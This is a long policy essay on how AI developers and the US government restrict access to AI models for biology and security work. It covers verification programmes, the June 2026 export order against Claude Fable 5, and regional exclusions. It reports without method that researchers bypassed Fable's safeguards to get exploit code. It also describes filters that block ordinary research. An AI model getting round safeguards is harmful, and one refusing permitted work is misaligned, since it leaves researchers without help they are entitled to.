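The last two will remain partly guesswork, because such people are rare and don't answer surveys. The first three can be studied with ordinary research. Developers already have records of blocked requests and could ask a sample of users what happened afterwards. Anthropic could also compare what the same laboratories did with Opus 5.5 before and after its filter changed in early November. Publishing summary figures from such work would reveal very little to an attacker.

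## Verification programmes and the researchers who cannot join them

A developer that knows who is asking can treat a vaccine researcher differently from someone posing as one, even if their requests are identical. Anthropic and OpenAI try to do this through verification programmes. In biology, these programmes are mostly for organisations, so a scientist who works alone, or whose university will not apply, can usually use only the public model.

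### Answering according to who asks

Wybitul (2025) begins *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* with the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, and so might someone who wants a virus that antibodies do not recognise.

When a model answers everyone, someone who expects it to refuse an openly harmful question can split the question into several ordinary ones and combine the answers.

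Wybitul proposes that developers refuse such borderline requests by default and answer them only for users who pass a check. A developer would work with specialists to sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof each one requires. In his example, anyone can ask about basic pathogen biology, a user who wants a protocol for CRISPR gene editing has to prove her identity, and a user who asks about viral surface proteins needs a biosafety certificate. When an answer falls into a restricted category, the system looks up the user's record and either continues or tells her which check she is missing. If the category is unclear, the system can answer but keep closer logs.

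An identity check costs less than $2 per user, according to Wybitul. It gives investigators a name if something goes wrong, which should deter some people, but it cannot reveal what a user intends. A biosafety certificate is harder to get and shows that the holder has had training in handling dangerous material.

Wybitul argues that, for requests developers already refuse, verification can't leave legitimate users worse off, since they can either accept the refusal or go through the check. This is true as long as the developer doesn't change its other rules. But a company that can send virologists to a special programme may be more willing to block virology for everyone else, which would leave those who can't join worse off than before.

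Verification involves a trade-off when it applies to requests that models now answer. Wybitul estimates that a very crude system, requiring a check for every question about pathogens, would affect 0.85 per cent of all queries. Virologists would account for a large share of those queries, but a single ten-minute check is a small burden for anyone able to pass it. Much therefore depends on which checks a developer chooses. Wybitul warns that requiring certificates unavailable in some countries could shut out legitimate researchers, and that linking real names to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

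### OpenAI's terms for biologists

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations the use of the company's main models for biological work. Applicants must prove their identity, their workplace and their authority to act for the organisation, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. The permitted purposes are broad and include vaccine development, public health, data analysis and supervised teaching.

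On the form, the organisation must attest to its own security, including misconduct policies with a reporting channel, insider controls (such as background checks where appropriate), and a named person who watches for misuse. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access. If somebody uses its credentials in breach of the terms and a third party sues, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. OpenAI may suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", without a refund. It can also change the terms by posting new ones online, which the organisation accepts by continuing to use the programme.

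OpenAI has a separate family of models, GPT-Rosalind, for more advanced work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access. Discovery is for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation approved for Discovery needs another review before it can get Research access.

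Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement can apply for GPT-Rosalind. A laboratory without one can apply through the Rosalind Academic Plan, which includes free seats, but only if it belongs to a university in the United States. The head of the laboratory applies on its behalf, and approval doesn't extend to other departments. An ordinary subscription doesn't give access.

At launch, OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only to qualified customers in the United States, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-Rosalind, a Biology Model for Early-Stage Research*. The company later extended access to selected US government and allied partners for biodefence work.

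### Anthropic's two programmes

Biologists who want Anthropic's less restricted model, Mythos, apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company provides the model to vetted organisations and by default keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The programme started slowly. In late August 2026, more than two months after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was building with the US government. By 9 November it was describing the programme as "recently expanded".

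The Cyber Verification Program has a clearer ladder. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether a weakness is real. Organisations and individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on systems and the writing of exploits. It is for organisations only, with up to 75 approved users each.
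- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and payment networks. It is also for organisations only, with up to 25 users, and the US government takes part in the review.

Individuals applying for Defense Access need a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. They must also describe their security work and accept the terms. Firms that want Red Team Access must show more, which Anthropic lets them do in several ways. An established testing firm can point to an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller one can offer a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and a redacted report or client reference. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected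 applicants can reapply after seven days.

None of this helps a biologist, because approval for security work leaves the biology filters in place.

The table shows who could apply to each programme in late 2026 and what the companies wrote about location on their programme pages. Every programme is also closed to people in countries the developer does not serve.

| Programme | Who may apply | Location |
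|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Organisations | No countries named |
| GPT-Rosalind, institutional route (OpenAI) | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | No countries named |
| Rosalind Academic Plan (OpenAI) | Heads of university laboratories | United States only |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Organisations | No countries named on the product page |
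| Cyber Verification Program, Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals | No countries named |
| Cyber Verification Program, higher tiers (Anthropic) | Organisations | No countries named |

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* named no countries, but it said the company considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone diverts the model's abilities or compels the organisation to give access. These are reasonable worries, since an honest researcher may be unable to resist an order from the security services. The criteria still allow Anthropic to refuse an organisation because of where it is, however well it behaves, and an applicant can't tell from the page how Anthropic would assess her country.

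### How Anthropic chose the first defenders

Anthropic had already faced the question of whom to trust in April 2026, when it decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company feared people would use it for attacks. Anthropic instead gave it to about 50 early partners under a scheme called Project Glasswing. These partners included technology companies, financial institutions and US government agencies (Business Today, 2026), and they used the model to look for weaknesses in their own code before attackers could find them.

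In June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including India. New members first had to meet its security requirements. According to the technology site IDM, Anthropic planned to prioritise operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software and safety testers in later rounds.

Anthropic chose the members and wrote the entry requirements, though by June it was deploying the next version, Mythos 5, in collaboration with the US government. The choice of members was sensible in one respect, because when a large software company repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries with no member. This helps a hospital or tax office with locally written software much less, because nobody in the scheme has a reason to examine that software. Even if "more than 15" countries meant 20, about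 nine in ten of the UN's 193 member states had no organisation in the June expansion.

The early members also kept an advantage. When Anthropic introduced its three tiers in October, it moved Glasswing members into the highest one without requiring new approval for current models, while other organisations had to go through the in-depth review.

Still, Anthropic loosened its restrictions within about six months, going from some 50 chosen partners to a programme in which independent researchers can apply for some of the same abilities and hope for an answer in two days. This is good evidence that narrow initial access need not be permanent. Restrictions on biology may take longer to loosen because a released virus, unlike a software flaw, can't be fixed with a patch.

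### Complaints from Brazil and Taiwan

The researcher whose overnight Codex task stopped with a notice about "Trusted Access" uses AI tools for genomics, teaching and laboratory planning. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, the researcher also argues that useful scientific abilities should not be reserved for people at selected institutions. Scientists in Brazil and elsewhere already have less computing power, specialised software and laboratory material than their colleagues in richer places. The researcher writes that AI could make up for some of this, but that broad biology restrictions risk adding another barrier.

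A virologist in Taiwan replied that OpenAI had blocked their work too. They pay for a personal account because their university has no budget for an institutional one, and the automated help service kept sending them the instructions for setting up a workspace. One blocked question was whether the acidity inside a cell changes as an enterovirus multiplies in it. They suggested that OpenAI could accept a university web page, staff card or institutional email address as proof that someone is a scientist.

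Others in the discussion had similar trouble. One could not get help proofreading a finished manuscript and found that registering was no use to an individual researcher. A doctoral student in immunology in the United States, whose department pays for a personal account, reported losing help with half of their work. That student could not apply as an individual either, so nationality is not the only barrier.

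These are a few people's accounts, and nobody has checked them. People who get the answers they want have little reason to post on a complaints thread, so the thread can't show how often this happens. The Taiwanese virologist may have had a better chance than they thought, because OpenAI's form accepts applicants who have no existing organisation account. But somebody with authority to bind the university would still have to sign the form, vouch for the university's security and accept the indemnity. A university that won't pay for a subscription may be unwilling to accept an open-ended liability for one virologist.

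### Trustworthiness or standing

A good criterion should be harder for a dishonest applicant to meet than for an honest one with the same resources. An identity check does reasonably well by this standard, because only the dishonest applicant has much to fear from being identified. A record of published research does better, since it takes years to build. A promise to report misuse fails the standard because both applicants can make it equally easily.

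The requirement for an Enterprise or Business agreement is a poor criterion because it mainly measures wealth. Honest and dishonest organisations can meet it equally easily if they have the money. Anthropic's stated worry about biology includes well-resourced groups, and such a group could register a company, hire a security officer and sign a contract. A careful virologist on a public salary in Taipei or São Paulo might not be able to do any of these.

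Developers can answer that some of the requirements have a different purpose. An honest scientist with a weak password is still a danger if an attacker takes over the account. Secure logins and regular access reviews reduce that risk, and an employer can investigate its staff in ways that a company on another continent cannot. The indemnity also gives the employer a financial reason to pay attention. These advantages are real, but poor institutions would have to buy safeguards that rich ones usually have already.

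OpenAI's terms include questions about background checks and insider threats because affiliation is not enough, since a person with a respectable employer may still misuse the access. The biology programmes assess a combination of identity, security and ability to pay, so an applicant who is rejected for lack of money may still be trustworthy on identity and security.

The Academic Plan is the hardest to explain in these terms. Suppose that two virologists have the same training, the same publications and equally secure laboratories, one in Boston and one in Taipei, and that neither university has an agreement with OpenAI. Only the virologist in Boston can apply for free seats. OpenAI may find American universities easier to check, or may be testing the offer at home before extending it. Either would be an understandable reason for a pilot, but neither is evidence about whether the virologist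 in Taipei is dangerous.

### Vetting across borders

Checking a stranger in another country is difficult. Documents can be forged, a genuine scientist can lend an account to someone else, and no single register lists the world's biologists. The same problem helped defeat the plan to show the missing details of the H5N1 papers only to approved scientists. A developer that starts with institutions it can telephone is also responding to this problem.

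However, both companies already check academics in many countries when they offer cheap subscriptions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* accepts individual faculty members and postdoctoral researchers, including biologists, in supported countries if they have a suitable affiliation and have published in their field in the past three years. Anthropic offers 10,000 free and discounted seats to scientists around the world, and verifies the head of each laboratory. Anthropic accepts government photo IDs from most countries for identity checks, but not the employee badges that the Taiwanese virologist had in mind. DNA synthesis companies also verify laboratories that order sequences of dangerous pathogens.

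Companies lose little when they give a discount to the wrong person, so these checks would be too weak on their own for the most hazardous virology. They could support a middle tier for individuals, like Anthropic's Defense Access. A virologist who proved her identity and showed that she had published research could then ask about replication and cell chemistry, and get help with failed experiments on less dangerous viruses. The developer would keep logs and refuse to help with work that might make a pathogen more harmful. The American doctoral student proposed a similar scheme on the forum, with a yearly check of transcripts, grants and publications. The student also asked for a background check and admitted that it would be easier for US citizens.

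Individual credentials would leave out some people who deserve access, such as hospital technicians or new doctoral students with no publications. A laboratory head or biosafety officer could vouch for one named person on one project without committing the whole university to a contract. The developer could also provide the secure workspace so that small laboratories did not have to build their own. This would take money and staff time, probably more per user than a large corporate account, which may be partly why developers have been slow to offer it.

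Verification by national bodies would do more for researchers in countries that the companies know little about. Many governments already license laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A biosafety regulator or academy of sciences could certify its own researchers, and the developer could accept the certificate as proof. Wybitul recommends working with regional authorities in this way, and manually approving people who have no certificate in the meantime.

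Such bodies could also abuse the power. A government might certify scientists from its own weapons programme or refuse a researcher who had criticised it. Some countries also have no suitable regulator. A developer would need to be able to reject certificates from bodies it had good reason to distrust, and to offer another way to be verified to people whose governments would not vouch for them.

Still, under the arrangement the developer would no longer be the only judge of which scientists deserve its trust, though it could go on setting the level of risk it will tolerate. At present, a virologist who wants fuller answers has to satisfy a foreign company, under terms the company can rewrite. A public regulator in her own country would at least have some claim to act for her, and it already decides which pathogens she may keep.

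## State control of technical knowledge and the US order against Claude Fable 5

Governments restricted dangerous technical knowledge long before AI developers did. Their main tool is export control, which requires a licence to send certain goods, or information about making and using them, to other countries. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5, and within hours nobody in the world could use the model.

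### How export control covers knowledge

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. Its regulations define "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using something. Exporting a fermenter for growing bacteria may require a licence, and so may exporting unpublished instructions for building one.

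The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person as an export even when it happens inside the United States. The law treats this "deemed export" as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a guide for the university's researchers, explains that a release can happen through a conversation or an inspection of equipment. A professor in Boston who describes a controlled process to a Chinese doctoral student may therefore need the same licence as if she had sent the description to Beijing.

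Two exclusions protect most academic science. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, published information, apart from some encryption code, and fundamental research that scientists intend to publish need no licence. The 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations extends this to manuscripts that authors send to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers. But a note to the Bureau's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* limits the research exclusion to what the research produces. Controlled technology supplied for the research can still need a licence, so a scientist might need one to use a tool even if she is free to publish the result.

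Many governments coordinate their lists through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that began in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members, 42 countries and the European Union, agree on which chemicals, pathogens, toxins, equipment and related technology to control. The published lists exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research. They have no legal force of their own, so each member writes them into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. China and Brazil are not members, so a laboratory in São Paulo may have to wait for a licence under a list that Brazil did not help to write.

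### Two scientists who went to court

In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper on airborne H5N1 bird flu to the American journal *Science*. The government relied on the European Union's export rules, which incorporate the Australia Group's lists. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April, and the paper appeared in June.

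His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, still wanted a court to decide whether the government could demand a licence for a scientific paper. It argued that the work was basic research. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem disagreed, because making the virus airborne was a practical aim and the paper contained methods that were not yet public. An appeal court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside in July 2015 without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence. It found that the medical centre had no sufficient interest in suing, since the government had granted the licence. The paper probably would not have needed one under the American exclusion for manuscripts.

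As a graduate student at Berkeley in the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. US law then classed strong encryption as a munition, and officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government could not require permission for it in advance. He won in the district court, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States*. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm final deadline for their decisions, and that applicants could not get meaningful court review of a refusal.

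That decision never became a binding precedent, because the appeals court withdrew it that autumn to rehear the case with more judges. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Bernstein challenged the remaining rules, but a judge dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it did not intend to enforce them against him.

Both scientists published, but neither got a final ruling on the limits of the state's power. A government can avoid such a ruling by granting the licence or loosening the rule before the last court decides. That helps the person who sued but leaves the law unclear for the next person.

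### From release to shutdown

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that invited developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary and deliberately avoided licensing, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of cybersecurity partners. Government testers had already examined Fable. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reports that, according to people close to the matter, agencies within the Commerce Department had approved the launch.

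Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. They got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing that the weakness could be exploited. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

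On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that "until further notice" the company needed a licence to export either model to any destination or to provide it to any foreign person, wherever that person was (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The requirement also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Fable was offline by about 10 p.m.

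Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. Fable had already been sending nearly all biology questions to Opus 4.8, so a virologist would have noticed little difference in those answers. But she would have lost Fable's help with programming and statistics because of a dispute about hacking.

### What the government, Anthropic and security experts said

In his letter, Lutnick justified the order by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The next day, David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, wrote that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that its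 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Sacks called the order a reluctant last resort.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the best case for government intervention. Anthropic itself had decided that the model was too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. If people could easily bypass those safeguards, the public version might be dangerous too, and governments intervene when other products pose risks of that size.

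Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor weaknesses. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest. Anthropic believes nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to such methods. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warns that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

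Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side on the facts. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who later complained about Fable's safeguards, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Security leaders made a similar point in their open letter, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They also wanted regulators to use "a democratic rule-making process" and give companies time to fix problems, Defense One (2026) reported. Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, thought export control was the wrong tool because it cut off allies just when they were supposed to be using the model for defence.

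The government published no evidence of its own, so Anthropic has the stronger argument about the particular flaw. Whether the government was entitled to be cautious is a separate question. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two ways to decide when to restrict a model. A government can ask whether the model adds much to what an adversary could get elsewhere, known as the uplift test. Or it can restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. The second way is easier to administer, and Hoefer takes it seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread.

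Anthropic relied on the first test in its defence, but its own filters often work more like the second, since they block biology questions that other companies' models answer. A virologist could make the same complaint about Anthropic that Anthropic made about the government. The company could answer that it usually sends her questions to a weaker model, whereas the government made it withdraw a product from everyone over one finding. The government's order was more severe, but the reasoning is much the same.

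### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, where they met officials almost daily. On 18 June four members of the U.S. House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether he had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

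Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing in part that the order exceeded the department's powers.

Three days later Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request.

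The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It had also trained a new safety classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests, so ordinary users bore some of the burden of satisfying the government. They would have seen another Anthropic filter and had no sign that the government had asked for it.

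In August, five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration what legal authority it had to informally request changes to a model while the developer faced a possible penalty. They also asked how a company could appeal. Such requests can make it hard to tell who made a hazard rule, because a restriction that looks private may have begun as a condition in talks with a government.

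### Whether the law allowed it

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it notify a company that a particular export needs a licence because of the risk that foreign military intelligence will get it. Such a notice, which officials call an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately, and the department need not publish it. This one became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June.

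The main legal doubt is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the bureau told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would hardly have been necessary if the department already had that power.

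Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply, that a rival could copy a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from object code, yet under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model shouldn't make every answer a release of technology.

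*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government. A model's answer might itself count as controlled technology if it contained the information necessary to build a cyberweapon. That would justify stopping dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop them. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face but calls the letter "standardless".

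Courts have less power over export control than over most government action. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts it from the federal law that generally requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets people challenge decisions as arbitrary. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute, as Legion did in a lawsuit filed a week before the controls ended.

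Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said no other department had formally reviewed it and none had needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that it was based on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments, pointing to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says researchers at the centre have tested both the original and the new safeguards and consider both extraordinarily strong.

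### State control and private refusal compared

The table sets the June order beside the ordinary system of export licences and a developer's own refusals.

| | Ordinary export licensing | The June 2026 order | A developer's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute and regulations | The same statute, in a new and disputed reading | Terms of service and the freedom to choose customers |
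| Published criteria | Detailed lists of controlled items | None | A general policy, but not the exact limits of the filter |
| Notice | Published rules | A private letter, after a reported 90-minute warning | Published policy, but often no warning before a block |
| Licence procedure | Application, with review by several departments | Licence required, but no stated test for getting one | Verification programmes, at the company's discretion |
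| Judicial review | Limited | Limited, and slower than the order | Very little |
| Reach | Exports, and foreign nationals at home | All foreign nationals, and in practice every user | Users in every country the company serves |
| Speed | Often months for a new rule | Under five hours from letter to shutdown | Seconds to block a request, weeks to revise a filter |

People who want public rules for AI usually expect them to be open, to apply equally to similar companies and to give those affected a chance to answer. The June order did badly on all three. Lutnick sent it only to Anthropic, although the company and several outside experts believed that rival models could do the same things. An official told Axios that the others did not reach Mythos's level, but the government never published a definition of that level. Lutnick's letter was less specific about what the government required than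 Anthropic's usage policy is about what the company forbids. The order also had close counterparts to the three faults that the judges found in Bernstein's case: unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and little prospect of review.

The government did at least have to answer for the order. Members of both parties demanded reasons, Kessler had to defend the decision in public, and a customer could ask a judge to cancel it. Courts can also overrule the executive, as a federal judge did in August when striking down the Pentagon's separate decision to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, ruling that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). By contrast, nobody can make Anthropic explain to a committee why its filter blocks toxicology. But all this scrutiny of the government came after the shutdown, and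 much of it after the order had ended. Kessler was also content with the uncertainty, telling the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary scheme.

Unlike Anthropic, the government also has a mandate from Americans to control exports, even if this order went beyond it. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and Lutnick serves an elected president. But the order named foreigners, who cannot vote in the United States, whether they are a virologist in Taipei or a German engineer who lives in San Francisco and pays American taxes. Anthropic has no mandate from them either, but its biology filter at least treats a question from São Paulo like one from Boston, while the 26 June letter restored Mythos to American institutions first.

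A government can reply that refusing to export something is different from ruling the people who wanted it. Foreigners have no general right to American technology, and Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few of them can have come to depend on it. The reply would be weaker for a model that foreign hospitals or banks already used every day. Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, doubts that the order was really about foreigners. He told Scientific American, in *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, that the aim was to stop everyone, including Americans, and that export control was the legal tool the administration had.

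European politicians reacted as if their countries had been the target. Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, who disagree on most issues, were among those who amplified calls for Europe to control its own AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order was not a deliberate attempt to cut off an ally's access. He is probably right, since Americans lost the model too. But European users have no more say in an accidental cutoff than in a deliberate one.

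Fouchier was better placed in this respect. His own government demanded the licence. He could vote against that government, and it had helped negotiate the lists it was applying. Governments could likewise agree on which AI abilities to restrict, and each could apply the rules to its own companies and hear complaints from its own scientists. That would give more of the people affected a government to complain to, though users in countries outside the agreement would still have none.

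## Blocked countries and Anthropic's five biology cases

An AI developer's supported-region policy lists the countries from which people may use its products. It bars scientists everywhere else from all uses of a model, not only the hazardous ones that filters target. A virologist in Minsk, for example, isn't allowed to use the model for her statistics, let alone for work on a pathogen. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which biologists had used Claude from countries it does not serve. The company could not tell whether any of them meant harm.

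### Which countries the developers leave out

OpenAI publishes only the places it supports and treats any country missing from the list as unsupported. The other two companies also list only the places they serve. The table compares the countries in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, as it stood in April 2026, with those where OpenAI and Google offered their APIs in June. (An API is the connection through which programmers build a model into their own software.)

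| Countries | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | No | Yes | No |
| Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen | No | Yes | Yes |

US sanctions restrict most trade with Cuba, Iran and North Korea, which probably explains part of the top row. Law doesn't easily explain the bottom row. OpenAI and Google are also American companies, and they served all eleven countries, so no general US law seems to have required Anthropic to leave them out. Anthropic may have had practical reasons, such as payment fraud, but it doesn't give any in its list. The exclusions mattered for biology. DR Congo has had repeated Ebola outbreaks and a large mpox epidemic, and its virologists need help as much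 as virologists elsewhere.

Anthropic has since shortened the list of excluded countries. Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (2026) reported in May that Ethiopians could use Claude. *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, named eleven countries that Anthropic still did not support in November. They were the ten in the table's top three rows and Yemen. If that list is complete, Anthropic began supporting the other ten countries in the bottom row within about seven months.

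China is the largest exclusion, and US law did not clearly require excluding it either, since export officials had long said that remote use was not an export. The law in the user's country may also be a reason for an exclusion. On an older help page, Google promised to expand in line with "local regulations and our AI principles". OpenAI's list includes no reasons for its exclusions.

Before 2024, OpenAI did not support China, but it did not consistently stop people there from connecting. That year it warned developers that from 9 July it would restrict API traffic from unsupported countries more tightly. According to *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July*, a developer who wanted to comply couldn't work out which of several projects was producing the traffic. After repeated enquiries, OpenAI's support staff indicated that it came from China or Hong Kong. OpenAI's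 *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* now warns that the company may block or suspend accounts used in such places. Even a customer from a supported country may have trouble logging in while travelling, so a Brazilian biologist could lose access to ChatGPT during a conference in Beijing.

### Who owns the laboratory

Some Chinese companies had been using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to organisations controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). These include any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. A biotech firm in Basel with a Chinese company as its majority owner would therefore lose access to Claude for all its staff, including the Swiss ones,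 while a Chinese biologist at a Swiss university could keep using it.

Anthropic's main reason for the exclusion was security, because authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic also worried that such companies would train their own models on Claude's answers and compete with firms in the United States and allied countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Anthropic's chief executive had publicly advocated technological sanctions on China. The exclusion thus serves several aims, only some of which concern mass harm, and a vaccine researcher in Shanghai can't tell which of them applies to her.

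In Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, the lawyer Nicholas Cook called the rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Since Anthropic was willing to give up these sales, its stated security concerns are probably sincere, at least in part.

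Anthropic still earns money from customers it later bans. *Claude封号简史*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, cites the company's share prospectus as showing that about 5 to 7 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom Anthropic later found in breach of its policies or terms. TMTPost puts that at between $1.65 billion and $2.31 billion. The figure covers every kind of breach, so the share from blocked countries is unknown.

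Enforcement has tightened during 2026. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, wrote in July that Anthropic had stepped up detection after reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had got round its rules. In November, Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported that organisations under Russian control would lose access, including through cloud platforms, on the 12th, when the policy announced in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) took effect. But Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the ban on Russian companies had been in force since 2025. Many of those affected had apparently not known about it.

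### Five biologists and one reseller platform

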